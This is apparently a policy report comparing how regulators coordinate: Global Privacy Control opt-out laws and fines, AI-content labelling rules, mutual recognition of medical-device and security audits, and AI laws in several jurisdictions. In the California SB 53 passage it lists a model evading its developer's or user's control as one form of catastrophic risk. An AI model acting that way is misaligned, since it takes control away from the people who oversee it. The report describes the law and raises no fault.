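Global Privacy Control (GPC) is designed much like Do Not Track. A browser with the setting switched on adds a 1 to every request it sends to a website, and with the setting off it adds nothing. The 1 means that the user does not want their data sold, shared with other companies or used to target advertising across sites. GPC is still a draft, and W3C's rules do not allow anyone to cite a draft as a W3C standard.

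GPC differs from Do Not Track mainly because some laws require companies to obey it. The draft lets each jurisdiction define words such as "sell", so Zimmeck and colleagues call GPC "jurisdiction-agnostic". Twelve American states had laws requiring companies to obey the signal in force by June 2026, according to CookieChimp's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2026), a guide from a company that sells consent software. California's rules took effect in January 2023 and Colorado's in July 2024. Connecticut, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Texas followed in January 2025, New Jersey and Minnesota in July, Maryland in October, and Delaware and Oregon in January 2026. Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed similar laws in 2026.

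These laws require businesses to accept "universal opt-out mechanisms" with certain features but don't mention GPC by name. Officials in five states (California, Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon) have confirmed that GPC qualifies, and it is the only entry on Colorado's official list.

The signal creates different duties in different states. In both California and Colorado, a business that receives it must stop selling the visitor's data. California also requires the business to stop sharing the data with others for advertising based on activity across different sites, and Colorado requires it to stop processing the data for targeted advertising. If a news site buys profiles of its readers' browsing elsewhere and uses them to choose advertisements, without passing any data on, Colorado's rule covers that use directly, while California's is aimed at the company that supplied the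 profiles.

California also requires the site to show visitors whether it has honoured the signal, for example with a short message (Goodwin, *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control in the Spotlight*, 2025). The two states' laws cover different businesses too. A manufacturer with revenue of $50 million and 5,000 online customers in each state must obey the signal from Californians, because California's law has a revenue test. Colorado's law doesn't apply to the manufacturer, because it depends on how many people's data a company handles, and 5,000 is too few.

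A site can satisfy both states by stopping all these uses and displaying the message. The harder problem is that the duty depends on where the visitor lives, which the signal does not show. Many sites guess from the visitor's internet address. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) argues in a letter to state enforcers that this guesswork deprives people of their rights when they travel, study in another state or use software that hides their location.

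A Congressional Research Service memo attached to the letter shows that the states treat such guesses differently. Minnesota's law accepts an internet address as enough evidence of where someone lives. California's law does not address this, but staff at its privacy agency told Wyden's office that Californians keep their rights wherever they are. Two students who share a room in Ohio, one from Minneapolis and the other from Los Angeles, could therefore send identical signals from the same address. The site could ignore the Minneapolis student's signal but would have to honour the one from the Los Angeles student.

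A site can avoid guessing where visitors live by honouring every signal, but it then loses advertising income from people whose states do not require it to do so. Osano, Usercentrics and Transcend, which sell consent software, told Wyden's office that they honour every signal. Other vendors let their customers choose, and OneTrust plans to ask visitors who appear to be from a state without that requirement to confirm where they live. Adding a state code to the signal would remove the guesswork, but it would also give trackers another detail they could use to identify the user.

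The states also disagree about default settings. Most of their laws require the user to make an affirmative choice, but the privacy browser Brave sends the signal unless the user turns it off. Colorado accepts the signal from such browsers if they do not come installed on the device and their makers market them as opt-out tools. California's agency likewise treats choosing a privacy browser as a sufficient choice. Attorneys general elsewhere do not appear to have taken a position. A browser could avoid the question by asking each user once whether to send the signal.

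European law differs more fundamentally, because it generally requires consent before tracking begins. A site that receives no signal may sell a Californian's data but must ask a visitor in Paris for consent. GPC can express a refusal in both places, but it has no value for "yes", so it cannot replace every consent banner. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring standards for machine-readable choices, which would need to convey consent as well as refusal.

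### Fines and obedience

California has brought most of the cases over ignored signals, all of which ended in settlements or agreed orders.

| Company | Date | Payment | What regulators alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Its site did not process the signal at all |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | It gave advertisers data about readers of health articles despite the signal |
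| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | It applied the signal only to the device and streaming service in use, even for logged-in customers |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | It failed to process signals and made opting out needlessly difficult |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 to California, $150,000 to Minnesota | Some of its trackers ignored the signal |

California and Minnesota jointly investigated Polaris, a maker of off-road vehicles, and issued separate orders for overlapping conduct. Minnesota's order was the first under its privacy law (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris*, 2026). According to *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026), California counted at least five violations for each affected visit, because one tracker caused the browser to send data to several more companies. California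 can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation. No state lets consumers sue over an ignored signal.

From January 2027, California will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal. Chrome and Edge users currently need an extension to send one. Browser makers will probably find it easier to offer the setting to everyone than only to Californians, which would help residents of other states.

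Several studies have measured whether sites obey the signal. In March 2026 webXray, a privacy company, visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a Californian address and found that 55% set advertising cookies despite the signal (PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* (2026)). webXray markets its software to lawyers who bring privacy suits, so it benefits from a high figure. An earlier, more direct study, Consumer Reports' *Many Companies May Be Ignoring Opt-Out Requests Under State Privacy Laws*, found that 12 of 40 online retailers appeared to follow shoppers with advertisements on other sites after receiving the signal.

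Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, examined what happens after the signal reaches a site, which must then pass the user's choice to its advertising partners. The advertising industry's format for doing this, the Global Privacy Platform, is a string of characters with a separate section for each jurisdiction. California's section has 13 fields. The researchers crawled 7,896 sites from California between August and November 2025, once without opting out and then with three opt-out methods, including GPC. Only 15.4% of the sites used the format, and 82.7% of the advertisers in the data never received an opt-out string in this format or its predecessor.

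Advertisers can also read GPC directly from the browser, so a missing string does not prove that they were unaware of the user's choice. But none of the methods reduced the loading of advertising material more than slightly. The study counted only companies that publishers name as authorised sellers of their advertising space, so the result is less likely to reflect suppliers who may lawfully keep receiving data.

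These figures include sites that are exempt or too small for the law to cover, so they don't show how many sites broke the law. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025), a study of American banks' websites, found only 64 that respected the signal, but California's law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law. Even so, the results suggest that a legal duty has not been enough to make most sites obey. But the duty has given regulators grounds to act, which they never had with Do Not Track.

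### Marks on AI-generated content

By August 2026, the EU, China and California all had rules in force requiring a similar signal in images, sound and video made by AI. The maker attaches the signal, and platforms and viewers receive it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, sound and video their systems generate, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. The marking methods must be effective, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible, but the Act lists no data fields. People who use AI to make deepfakes or to write text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review must disclose this. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with the marking duty phasing in over the following months. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply (Xinhua's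 *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)).

China's rules, which took effect in September 2025, are much more specific. Providers must put a hidden label in the metadata (the descriptive data stored with the content) of every AI-generated file. The label goes in a field named "AIGC" and includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Content that might mislead the public also needs a visible or audible label. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the size of visible labels and how to embed the hidden one in each file type (OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*). Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label, tell viewers what they find and add their own details to the metadata.

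California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and sound, but not text. It requires a hidden mark that conveys the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers must let users add a visible label and offer a free tool that detects the provider's own content (ComplexDiscovery's *California’s AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe’s Article 50*).

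Companies are converging on one format for complying in Europe and California, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, which calls its records Content Credentials. A record holds statements about where a file came from and how it has changed, together with a digital fingerprint of the file and the signature of whoever made the statements. Software can then detect whether anyone has altered the file since. The format also accepts custom statements, so one record could contain every item of data that the three sets of rules require. Several duties would still be left over:

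| Requirement | EU | China | California | Is a C2PA record enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that AI made the content | Any effective machine-readable form | "AIGC" field in a set format | Hidden mark | Not in China, which requires its own field |
| Provider and content number | Not specified | Both | Both | Not in China, for the same reason |
| System version, date and time | Not specified | Not required | Required | Yes |
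| Resistance to removal | As far as feasible | Watermark recommended | As far as feasible | No, because metadata is easy to strip |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text | Content that may mislead, at set sizes | User's choice | No |
| Means of detection | Others must be able to detect the mark | Platforms must check files | Free public tool | No |

A company in Toronto that sells an image generator in all three places could still use one set of hidden marks. It would write the Chinese field into each image, embed a watermark (a pattern in the pixels that survives a screenshot better than metadata does), and then attach and sign the C2PA record. Signing must come last because a later change to the file would break its match with the fingerprint. A Chinese platform that adds its own details afterward could break the match this way, unless it also issues a new record. Visible labels would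 still have to follow local rules.

This solves the problem of joint compliance for hidden data, but not the problem of recognition. The EU code mentions Content Credentials as an example of suitable marking (Insurance Thought Leadership's *A Hidden Issue in New AI Laws*), but a mention does not create a presumption of conformity, as citation in the Official Journal would. There is also no worldwide system for numbering individual pieces of content, according to *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* by IPTC, which maintains the main standard for photo metadata. An image's number in one provider's records therefore can't be used to identify it in another's.

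A shared format is enough when laws differ only in the legal consequences they attach to a signal. California and Colorado can impose different duties based on the same bit because neither prohibits the browser from sending it, and China's extra field breaks no rule in Europe. If China required the user's real name in every file and the EU prohibited it, no format could satisfy both. The advertising industry has faced a milder version of this problem with its European consent string, which records a person's choices in detail. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that such a string can itself be personal data, so companies need a legal basis under the GDPR even to exchange it.

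## What happens when governments agree to accept each other's audits and tests?

Accepting a foreign audit takes more trust than sharing a data format, because the regulator may never visit the factory itself. Governments that share a format can still each attach their own duties to it. Countries have tried accepting each other's audits or tests for medical devices, computer security products and several other goods, and the arrangement for medical devices has gone furthest.

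### One audit for five regulators

ISO 13485 is an international management system standard for companies that make medical devices, like ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. It requires the maker of an insulin pump, for instance, to follow written procedures for design, purchasing, production and complaints, and to keep records that prove it. It does not set how accurate the pump must be. A European quality standard for AI providers takes the same approach. Where national laws differ, ISO 13485 often leaves room for them. For example, makers must keep records for at least the device's lifetime or the period that national law specifies, and never for less than two years.

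The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) uses this common text for an audit that serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The American member is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* (2025) traces the idea to a 2012 meeting of an international forum of device regulators, which led to a pilot from 2014 to 2016. The programme works in four steps:

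1. The regulators jointly assess private certifiers, which they call auditing organisations. Before recognising one, they examine its documents, visit its offices and watch it carry out three audits. They return later to watch more.
2. A device maker hires one of these organisations. Its auditors follow a public manual that links each task to a clause of ISO 13485 and to any extra national requirement.
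3. The auditors cover every member country where the maker sells its devices, according to Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Single Audit Program MDSAP Global QMS Progress* (2025). They grade each fault from 1 to 5.
4. The regulators receive the report, and each decides what to do about it.

Many of the national additions concern deadlines. If a device may have contributed to a death, its maker generally has 30 days to tell the FDA but only 10 days to tell Health Canada. ISO 13485 requires a procedure for notifying regulators but sets no deadline, so the auditors check that the maker's procedure meets both countries' deadlines.

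The regulators give the same audit report different legal effects. Health Canada accepts no other proof of a manufacturer's quality system, according to *MDSAP in a Nutshell* (2022), a guide from the auditing organisation SGS. *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, from the auditing organisation DEKRA, describes the report as one part of the evidence in Australia. South Korea uses the reports as an affiliate but does not help manage the programme.

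| Country | What a report can do | What the regulator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Supports the certificate that makers need to sell all but the lowest-risk devices | Decides whether to license each device |
| United States | Replaces routine FDA inspections | Inspects when it suspects a problem, and checks radiation rules itself |
| Brazil | Supports the manufacturing certificate that riskier devices need | Can suspend a product or inspect the factory after an urgent warning from the auditors |
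| Japan | Shows conformity before and after approval | Treats the report as one of several acceptable forms of proof |
| Australia | Counts towards the evidence of conformity | Weighs it with other evidence |
| South Korea | Can replace an on-site audit with a review of documents | Checks Korean requirements separately, and inspects after one grade 5 fault or two grade 4 faults |

By March 2026 the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) had 7,646 active sites, 53% of them registered with the FDA. In *Using MDSAP in reliance* (2026), Ishibashi, a scientist at Japan's device regulator, counts 31,426 audits in 82 countries between January 2018 and May 2025. In a 2024 Japanese survey that Ishibashi presented, 85% of organisations had been able to reduce on-site audits and 67.5% saw a cost benefit. South Korea received 54 reports or certificates in 2025 and waived the on-site inspection for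 40 of them.

An FDA official who spoke at the same workshop as Ishibashi reported that certified firms supplied 37% of the device entries imported into the United States in 2025. The share was 28% for the lowest-risk class and 59% for the highest. The FDA can also close some warning letters if an audit shows that the maker has fixed the fault, and it can ask the auditors to follow up a whistleblower's complaint.

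Convenience alone attracted few manufacturers. Halfway through the pilot, the regulators had recruited 45 of the 330 they were aiming for, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. Health Canada then decided to replace its own certification scheme with MDSAP, and since early 2019 manufacturers have needed the new certificate to sell there. The number of sites rose from 793 at the end of 2017 to 3,734 in early 2019. Canada's rule had a similar effect to the card networks' contracts, because one buyer or regulator with enough power made the common audit worth having. The other regulators benefited too, since a company that needed the audit for Canada also had to have it cover any other member country where it sold.

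Regulators have been slower to rely on the audits when deciding whether to approve a new device. McCarty (2025), in *Little interest shown in premarket use of MDSAP audits*, reported that interest was mainly in supervising devices already on sale. Brazil, however, uses the audit reports for the certificate that riskier devices need before approval.

### What the United States adopted, and what it added

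Until 2026 the FDA had its own detailed rules on makers' quality systems, and MDSAP auditors checked compliance with them as well as with ISO 13485. The programme therefore ran for nine years without the five countries having identical rules. On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced most of the text of those rules with a reference to the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, 2026). It had concluded that the standard was, taken as a whole, "substantially similar" to the old rules (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions*), so the change reduced duplicate paperwork more than it altered what makers have to do.

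NSF's *FDA QMSR What Changed and Why It Matters* describes the remaining American rules as an overlay on ISO 13485. They specify what complaint and servicing records must contain, including the device's identifying code, and require makers to check that labels are accurate before using them. They also extend the standard's special traceability requirements for implants to devices that support or sustain life. If a clause of the standard conflicts with the federal statute or another FDA rule, American law prevails.

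The FDA adopted ISO 13485 but does not accept certificates to it. A company with an ordinary certificate remains subject to routine FDA inspections, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA QMSR ISO 13485 Inspection Playbook*. An MDSAP report can replace those inspections, even if it describes the same factory as the certificate, because the FDA has helped to assess the MDSAP auditor and receives the full report, which also covers the requirements the US adds to the standard.

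Adopting the common text even gave American inspectors access to more records. Under the old rules, the FDA did not normally examine a company's internal audits, supplier audits or management reviews. Inspectors can now read them under a procedure that took effect on the same day as the new rule.

### Where recognition stopped for security products

The Common Criteria are a standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a government agency supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's certificates. In May 2000, a larger group of countries replaced that agreement with the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement.

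The standard has seven assurance levels, and the arrangement originally covered the first four. At level 2, evaluators study a description of the product's functions and an outline of its design, test the product and try fairly simple attacks. At level 4, they also examine source code or its equivalent and try more skilled attacks. A higher level means a deeper evaluation, but not necessarily a broader one. A maker could choose which security functions to have evaluated, so two firewalls certified at level 4 might have passed tests of different functions.

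In September 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement. They now recognise evaluations only up to level 2 unless these follow an agreed profile for that type of product, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. Government agencies, laboratories and companies write these "collaborative protection profiles" together. Each profile sets out the functions that a product such as a firewall must have, and supporting documents describe how to test them. A profile can include checks from as high as level 4. Certificates issued before the change kept their wider recognition.

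Trust was harder to maintain at the higher levels because the result depends more on the evaluator's skill and judgement. An agency in Ottawa can repeat a written test of a firewall, but it has much more trouble judging whether a foreign laboratory attacked a chip as cleverly as a real opponent would. The best attack methods are sensitive, so laboratories share them only within small groups. Mistakes also do more harm, since governments use highly certified chips in passports and to protect secrets. The members therefore accepted deeper evaluations only where they had first agreed on the tests. They can also refuse a certificate if recognising it would break their own law, or if the product will protect classified information.

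China and Russia have adopted versions of the Common Criteria as national standards, but they have stayed outside the arrangement and certify products through their own agencies. They and the arrangement's members do not accept each other's results, even though their standards are based on the same text. Smaller countries can join without issuing certificates themselves, as Cyprus did in August 2025 (Common Criteria's *News and Events*).

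European agencies already had a separate agreement, called SOG-IS, under which they recognised each other's higher-level certificates for smart cards and similar devices. The EU built its own certification scheme, the EUCC, on that work (ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*). National authorities could issue certificates from 27 February 2025 (ENISA's *EUCC in Application!*, 2025). The scheme is voluntary, but every member state must recognise its certificates. Bodies that certify at the highest level must also assess one another.

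The EUCC uses the same criteria as the worldwide arrangement. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024) explains that the arrangement's governments share the copyright in the criteria with ISO and IEC, and that the EUCC was to use the governments' version during a transition period. Recognition still extends further inside the EU than outside it. If a French agency certifies a payment chip at level 5, the certificate is valid at that level across the EU, but a Japanese agency in the worldwide arrangement has to recognise only the part of the evaluation up to level 2.

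### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The European Community and the United States tried to recognize each other's tests and inspections in six sectors at once through their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), which has annexes on telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational boats, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. Under most of the annexes, laboratories or inspectors on the exporter's side would check goods against the importer's rules, so the two sides' rules could remain different. For example, a laboratory in Stuttgart could test a radio against American limits on interference, and the American authorities would accept its report.

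The annexes on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility worked. Both concern interference with other equipment or with a network, which laboratories can measure. American and European laboratories already followed similar international rules on competence, and regulators could withdraw a faulty product later. The annex on boats also took effect, though it covered a much smaller trade.

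The electrical safety annex failed. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration insisted on assessing European laboratories itself, under the programme it already ran for American ones, and recognised none under the annex. American companies also had little to gain from the agreement, because makers of most low-voltage equipment can sell in Europe on their own declaration that it meets European requirements. European companies still needed a certificate from an approved laboratory for many products used in American workplaces.

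The annex on medical devices never came into full operation. According to the FDA's rule in the Federal Register (1998), it covered reports on makers' quality systems and some product evaluations. Before accepting these, each side had to satisfy itself that the other's assessment bodies were competent to apply its rules. The preamble to the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* requires more generally that recognition give assurance equivalent to that of a party's own procedures. The FDA inspected factories with its own staff, while European governments relied on private notified bodies paid by manufacturers.

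The process then stalled. Clinica's *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile* reported that the two sides had still not completed the formal list of assessment bodies. European companies began to doubt American motives. Clinica's *European industry fears the US is playing a cat and mouse game* raised the possibility that American regulators had agreed to include devices only as a negotiating tactic.

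Consumer groups had the opposite worry. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a transatlantic network of these groups, called the device annex "unacceptable" because it moved public duties to private bodies in another country. The groups also feared that an agreement would make rules harder to improve, since each side would have to consider the other before changing its own. Their objection to private auditors applies to MDSAP too, because the device maker chooses and pays the auditor. MDSAP's joint assessments and witnessed audits reduce that conflict of interest but don't remove it.

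The annex on medicines also failed at first, for a similar reason. It required the FDA to find each European country's inspectors equivalent to its own by a set deadline, and the FDA did not finish that work. The two sides wrote a new annex in 2017. By then American law expressly allowed the FDA to rely on foreign inspections, and its staff had spent several years observing European authorities audit one another. Drawing on those observations, the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of every EU member state for human medicines by July 2019, after a delay of two decades.

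### Does the same text produce the same practice?

When governments accept each other's audits and tests, they assume that two authorities applying the same rules will reach similar results. Company accounts offer a large test of this assumption. From 2005, the EU and many countries outside it required listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. Supporters expected this to make accounts clearer and easier to compare, and so make shares cheaper to trade.

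*Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) covers the years 2001 to 2009 in 35 countries that adopted the IFRS accounting rules and 21 that did not. It measures liquidity, or how cheaply investors can trade a share, partly by the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell it. This gap tends to narrow when investors trust a company's accounts.

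The EU introduced other financial laws in the same years. To separate their effects from those of IFRS, the researchers used differences in when companies published their first IFRS accounts, which depended on the month their financial year ended. They also surveyed securities regulators and accounting experts about when each country had substantially changed how it enforced accounting rules.

Liquidity rose by 18% to 23% in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which had all strengthened enforcement at about the time they adopted IFRS. Germany, for example, created a panel that examined about 130 companies in each of its first two years and found errors in roughly a third of them. There was little evidence of gains elsewhere, even in countries with strong regulators, such as Australia.

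Two further results suggested that enforcement mattered more than the text of the standards. Some companies had switched to IFRS voluntarily before it was compulsory, so the mandate barely changed their accounts. Their liquidity still rose when the mandate took effect, but only in the five countries. Japan strengthened enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS, and liquidity there rose by about 15%. The researchers cautioned that other reforms, such as changes to auditing, may have contributed, and that they had measured liquidity but not costs.

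Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, used the same evidence to argue instead that both the standards and the enforcement were necessary, because the largest gains appeared where countries changed the two together. The Japanese result counts against the claim that IFRS was necessary, although it comes from one country whose reforms differed from Europe's.

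In *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024) attribute more of the gains to the common standards. They reproduced the main 2013 finding but objected that its statistical method can produce biased estimates when countries adopt a change at different times. Using a narrower period, 2005 to 2007, and a different measure of trading costs, they found gains in EU countries that had not changed enforcement, including some with weaker regulators. The improvement was about three times as large for companies whose shares were expensive to trade as for those whose shares were cheap to trade. Outside the EU, they found only limited evidence of gains.

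According to accounting research by Cascino and Joachim Gassen, IFRS made companies' accounts only marginally more comparable overall. The substantial gains were among companies that complied closely, and the effect was larger in countries with tighter enforcement. IFRS probably helped some companies even where enforcement did not change, but countries could not rely on the text alone to produce similar accounts.

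### Why some arrangements lasted

The 1998 device annex and MDSAP covered similar products and both involved the FDA, but the annex required European assessors to learn a separate set of American rules. When MDSAP began, its members' rules already overlapped heavily with ISO 13485, so most of an auditor's work counted in every country. This overlap makes a joint audit cheaper than several national ones.

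The regulators also wrote their remaining differences into the audit manual. Canada could keep its 10-day deadline without persuading the others to adopt it, and an auditor in Mexico could check compliance with it without being an expert in Canadian law. But each added requirement lengthens the audit, so the savings would shrink if members kept adding them. Korea has only partly combined its audit with MDSAP's. Two certifiers there can conduct both audits together, but they spend extra days on the Korean rules and write a separate report.

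Under the 1998 annex, each side nominated its own assessors and asked the other to trust them. In contrast, the MDSAP regulators assess the same auditors together, and the EU's highest-level security certifiers assess one another. Without such shared oversight, a regulator has to trust that foreign checks are good enough. Countries adopted the text of IFRS without shared oversight, and each kept its own enforcement body, some much stricter than others.

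Regulators also need to be free to refuse a report, because few would join if they had to accept one they thought was wrong. This leaves companies with less certainty, but a rule about when regulators will refuse can restore some of it. A manufacturer applying in Korea, for example, knows in advance that a single grade 5 fault will bring an inspection. The 1998 annex also let regulators reject individual reports, but that freedom was not enough without a common core and shared oversight.

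The comparison has limits. MDSAP began more than a decade later, when regulators had more experience working together, and many of its companies joined because Canada required it.

The EU is still an observer of MDSAP, although at the programme's 2025 forum in Amsterdam it discussed how it might take part, according to Emergo by UL. The European edition of ISO 13485 gives makers a presumption of conformity with parts of EU device law. A notified body may consider an MDSAP report when planning its regular surveillance audits, but it must still do its own audit of the maker. A company in Munich that sells heart monitors in Paris and Toronto can therefore run its factory to one standard but still needs two audits.

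## Where do AI laws disagree, and over what?

When the device regulators set up their single audit, their rules already overlapped heavily. AI laws are much newer, and legislatures keep rewriting them. In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act, New York changed its law before it took effect, and Colorado replaced a law that it had never enforced. Some AI laws deal with the most capable models and the disasters they might cause, while others deal with any software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place.

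### The European Union

The AI Act covers both subjects. Its "high-risk" rules apply to AI used in listed areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it complies before selling it. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review (2026) calls this the first substantive amendment to the Act.

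The postponement did not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, providers have had to document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties.

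The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises models.

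### Three American laws from one template

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

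- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human supervision;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains, for example, how the developer decides whether a model's abilities have become dangerous and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These larger developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

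New York's legislature passed a different law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, then replaced most of its text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended law defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law on the same model, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes how it differs from the other two.

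| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Filing and fees for large developers | None | Disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Disclosure statement and fees |
| Format of risk summaries | Free | Free | Machine-readable |
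| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

### Decisions about people: Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies from January 2027 to software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Developers must tell the businesses that use the software its purpose, its limits and the kinds of data used to train it.

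Under Colorado's law, covered businesses must tell people that they use software in decisions about them. If someone is turned down, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The state's attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

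Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It mostly prohibits AI built or used for a harmful purpose, such as inciting people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully against a protected group. A difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. A Texas employer that has no such intent can therefore use a hiring tool that rejects more women than men without breaking the act, though ordinary employment law still applies.

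### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and, like the EU's Act, regulates both uses of AI and the models themselves. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and credit, and separate safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

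Japan's 2025 act on promoting AI has no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses, give advice and publish its findings.

Chinese regulators have issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI content, but the country has no single AI law. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must generally pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. The company is also responsible for keeping prohibited political content out of the chatbot's answers.

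### The fight over a national rule in the United States

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject. Congress has not barred states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also asked for a draft national law. The order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law by itself.

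Colorado's 2024 act was the only state law that the order criticised by name. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal court temporarily barred enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). A bill to replace the act reached the Colorado Senate four days later and passed within two weeks (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). xAI's suit was still pending when the governor signed the bill, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that the suit could delay the new law too.

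A second executive order, on 2 June 2026, set up voluntary reviews in which federal agencies can examine a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The order does not pre-empt the state laws, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini had found no federal challenge to the California and New York laws by July. The firm thought Illinois's law was more exposed to a challenge because it requires an annual audit.

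Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would not affect state laws on how people use AI, which should protect most of Colorado's. It would displace California's rule on publishing summaries of training data and part of the state's AI Transparency Act. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. That version would keep California's $500 million revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk, and set fines of up to $1 million a day.

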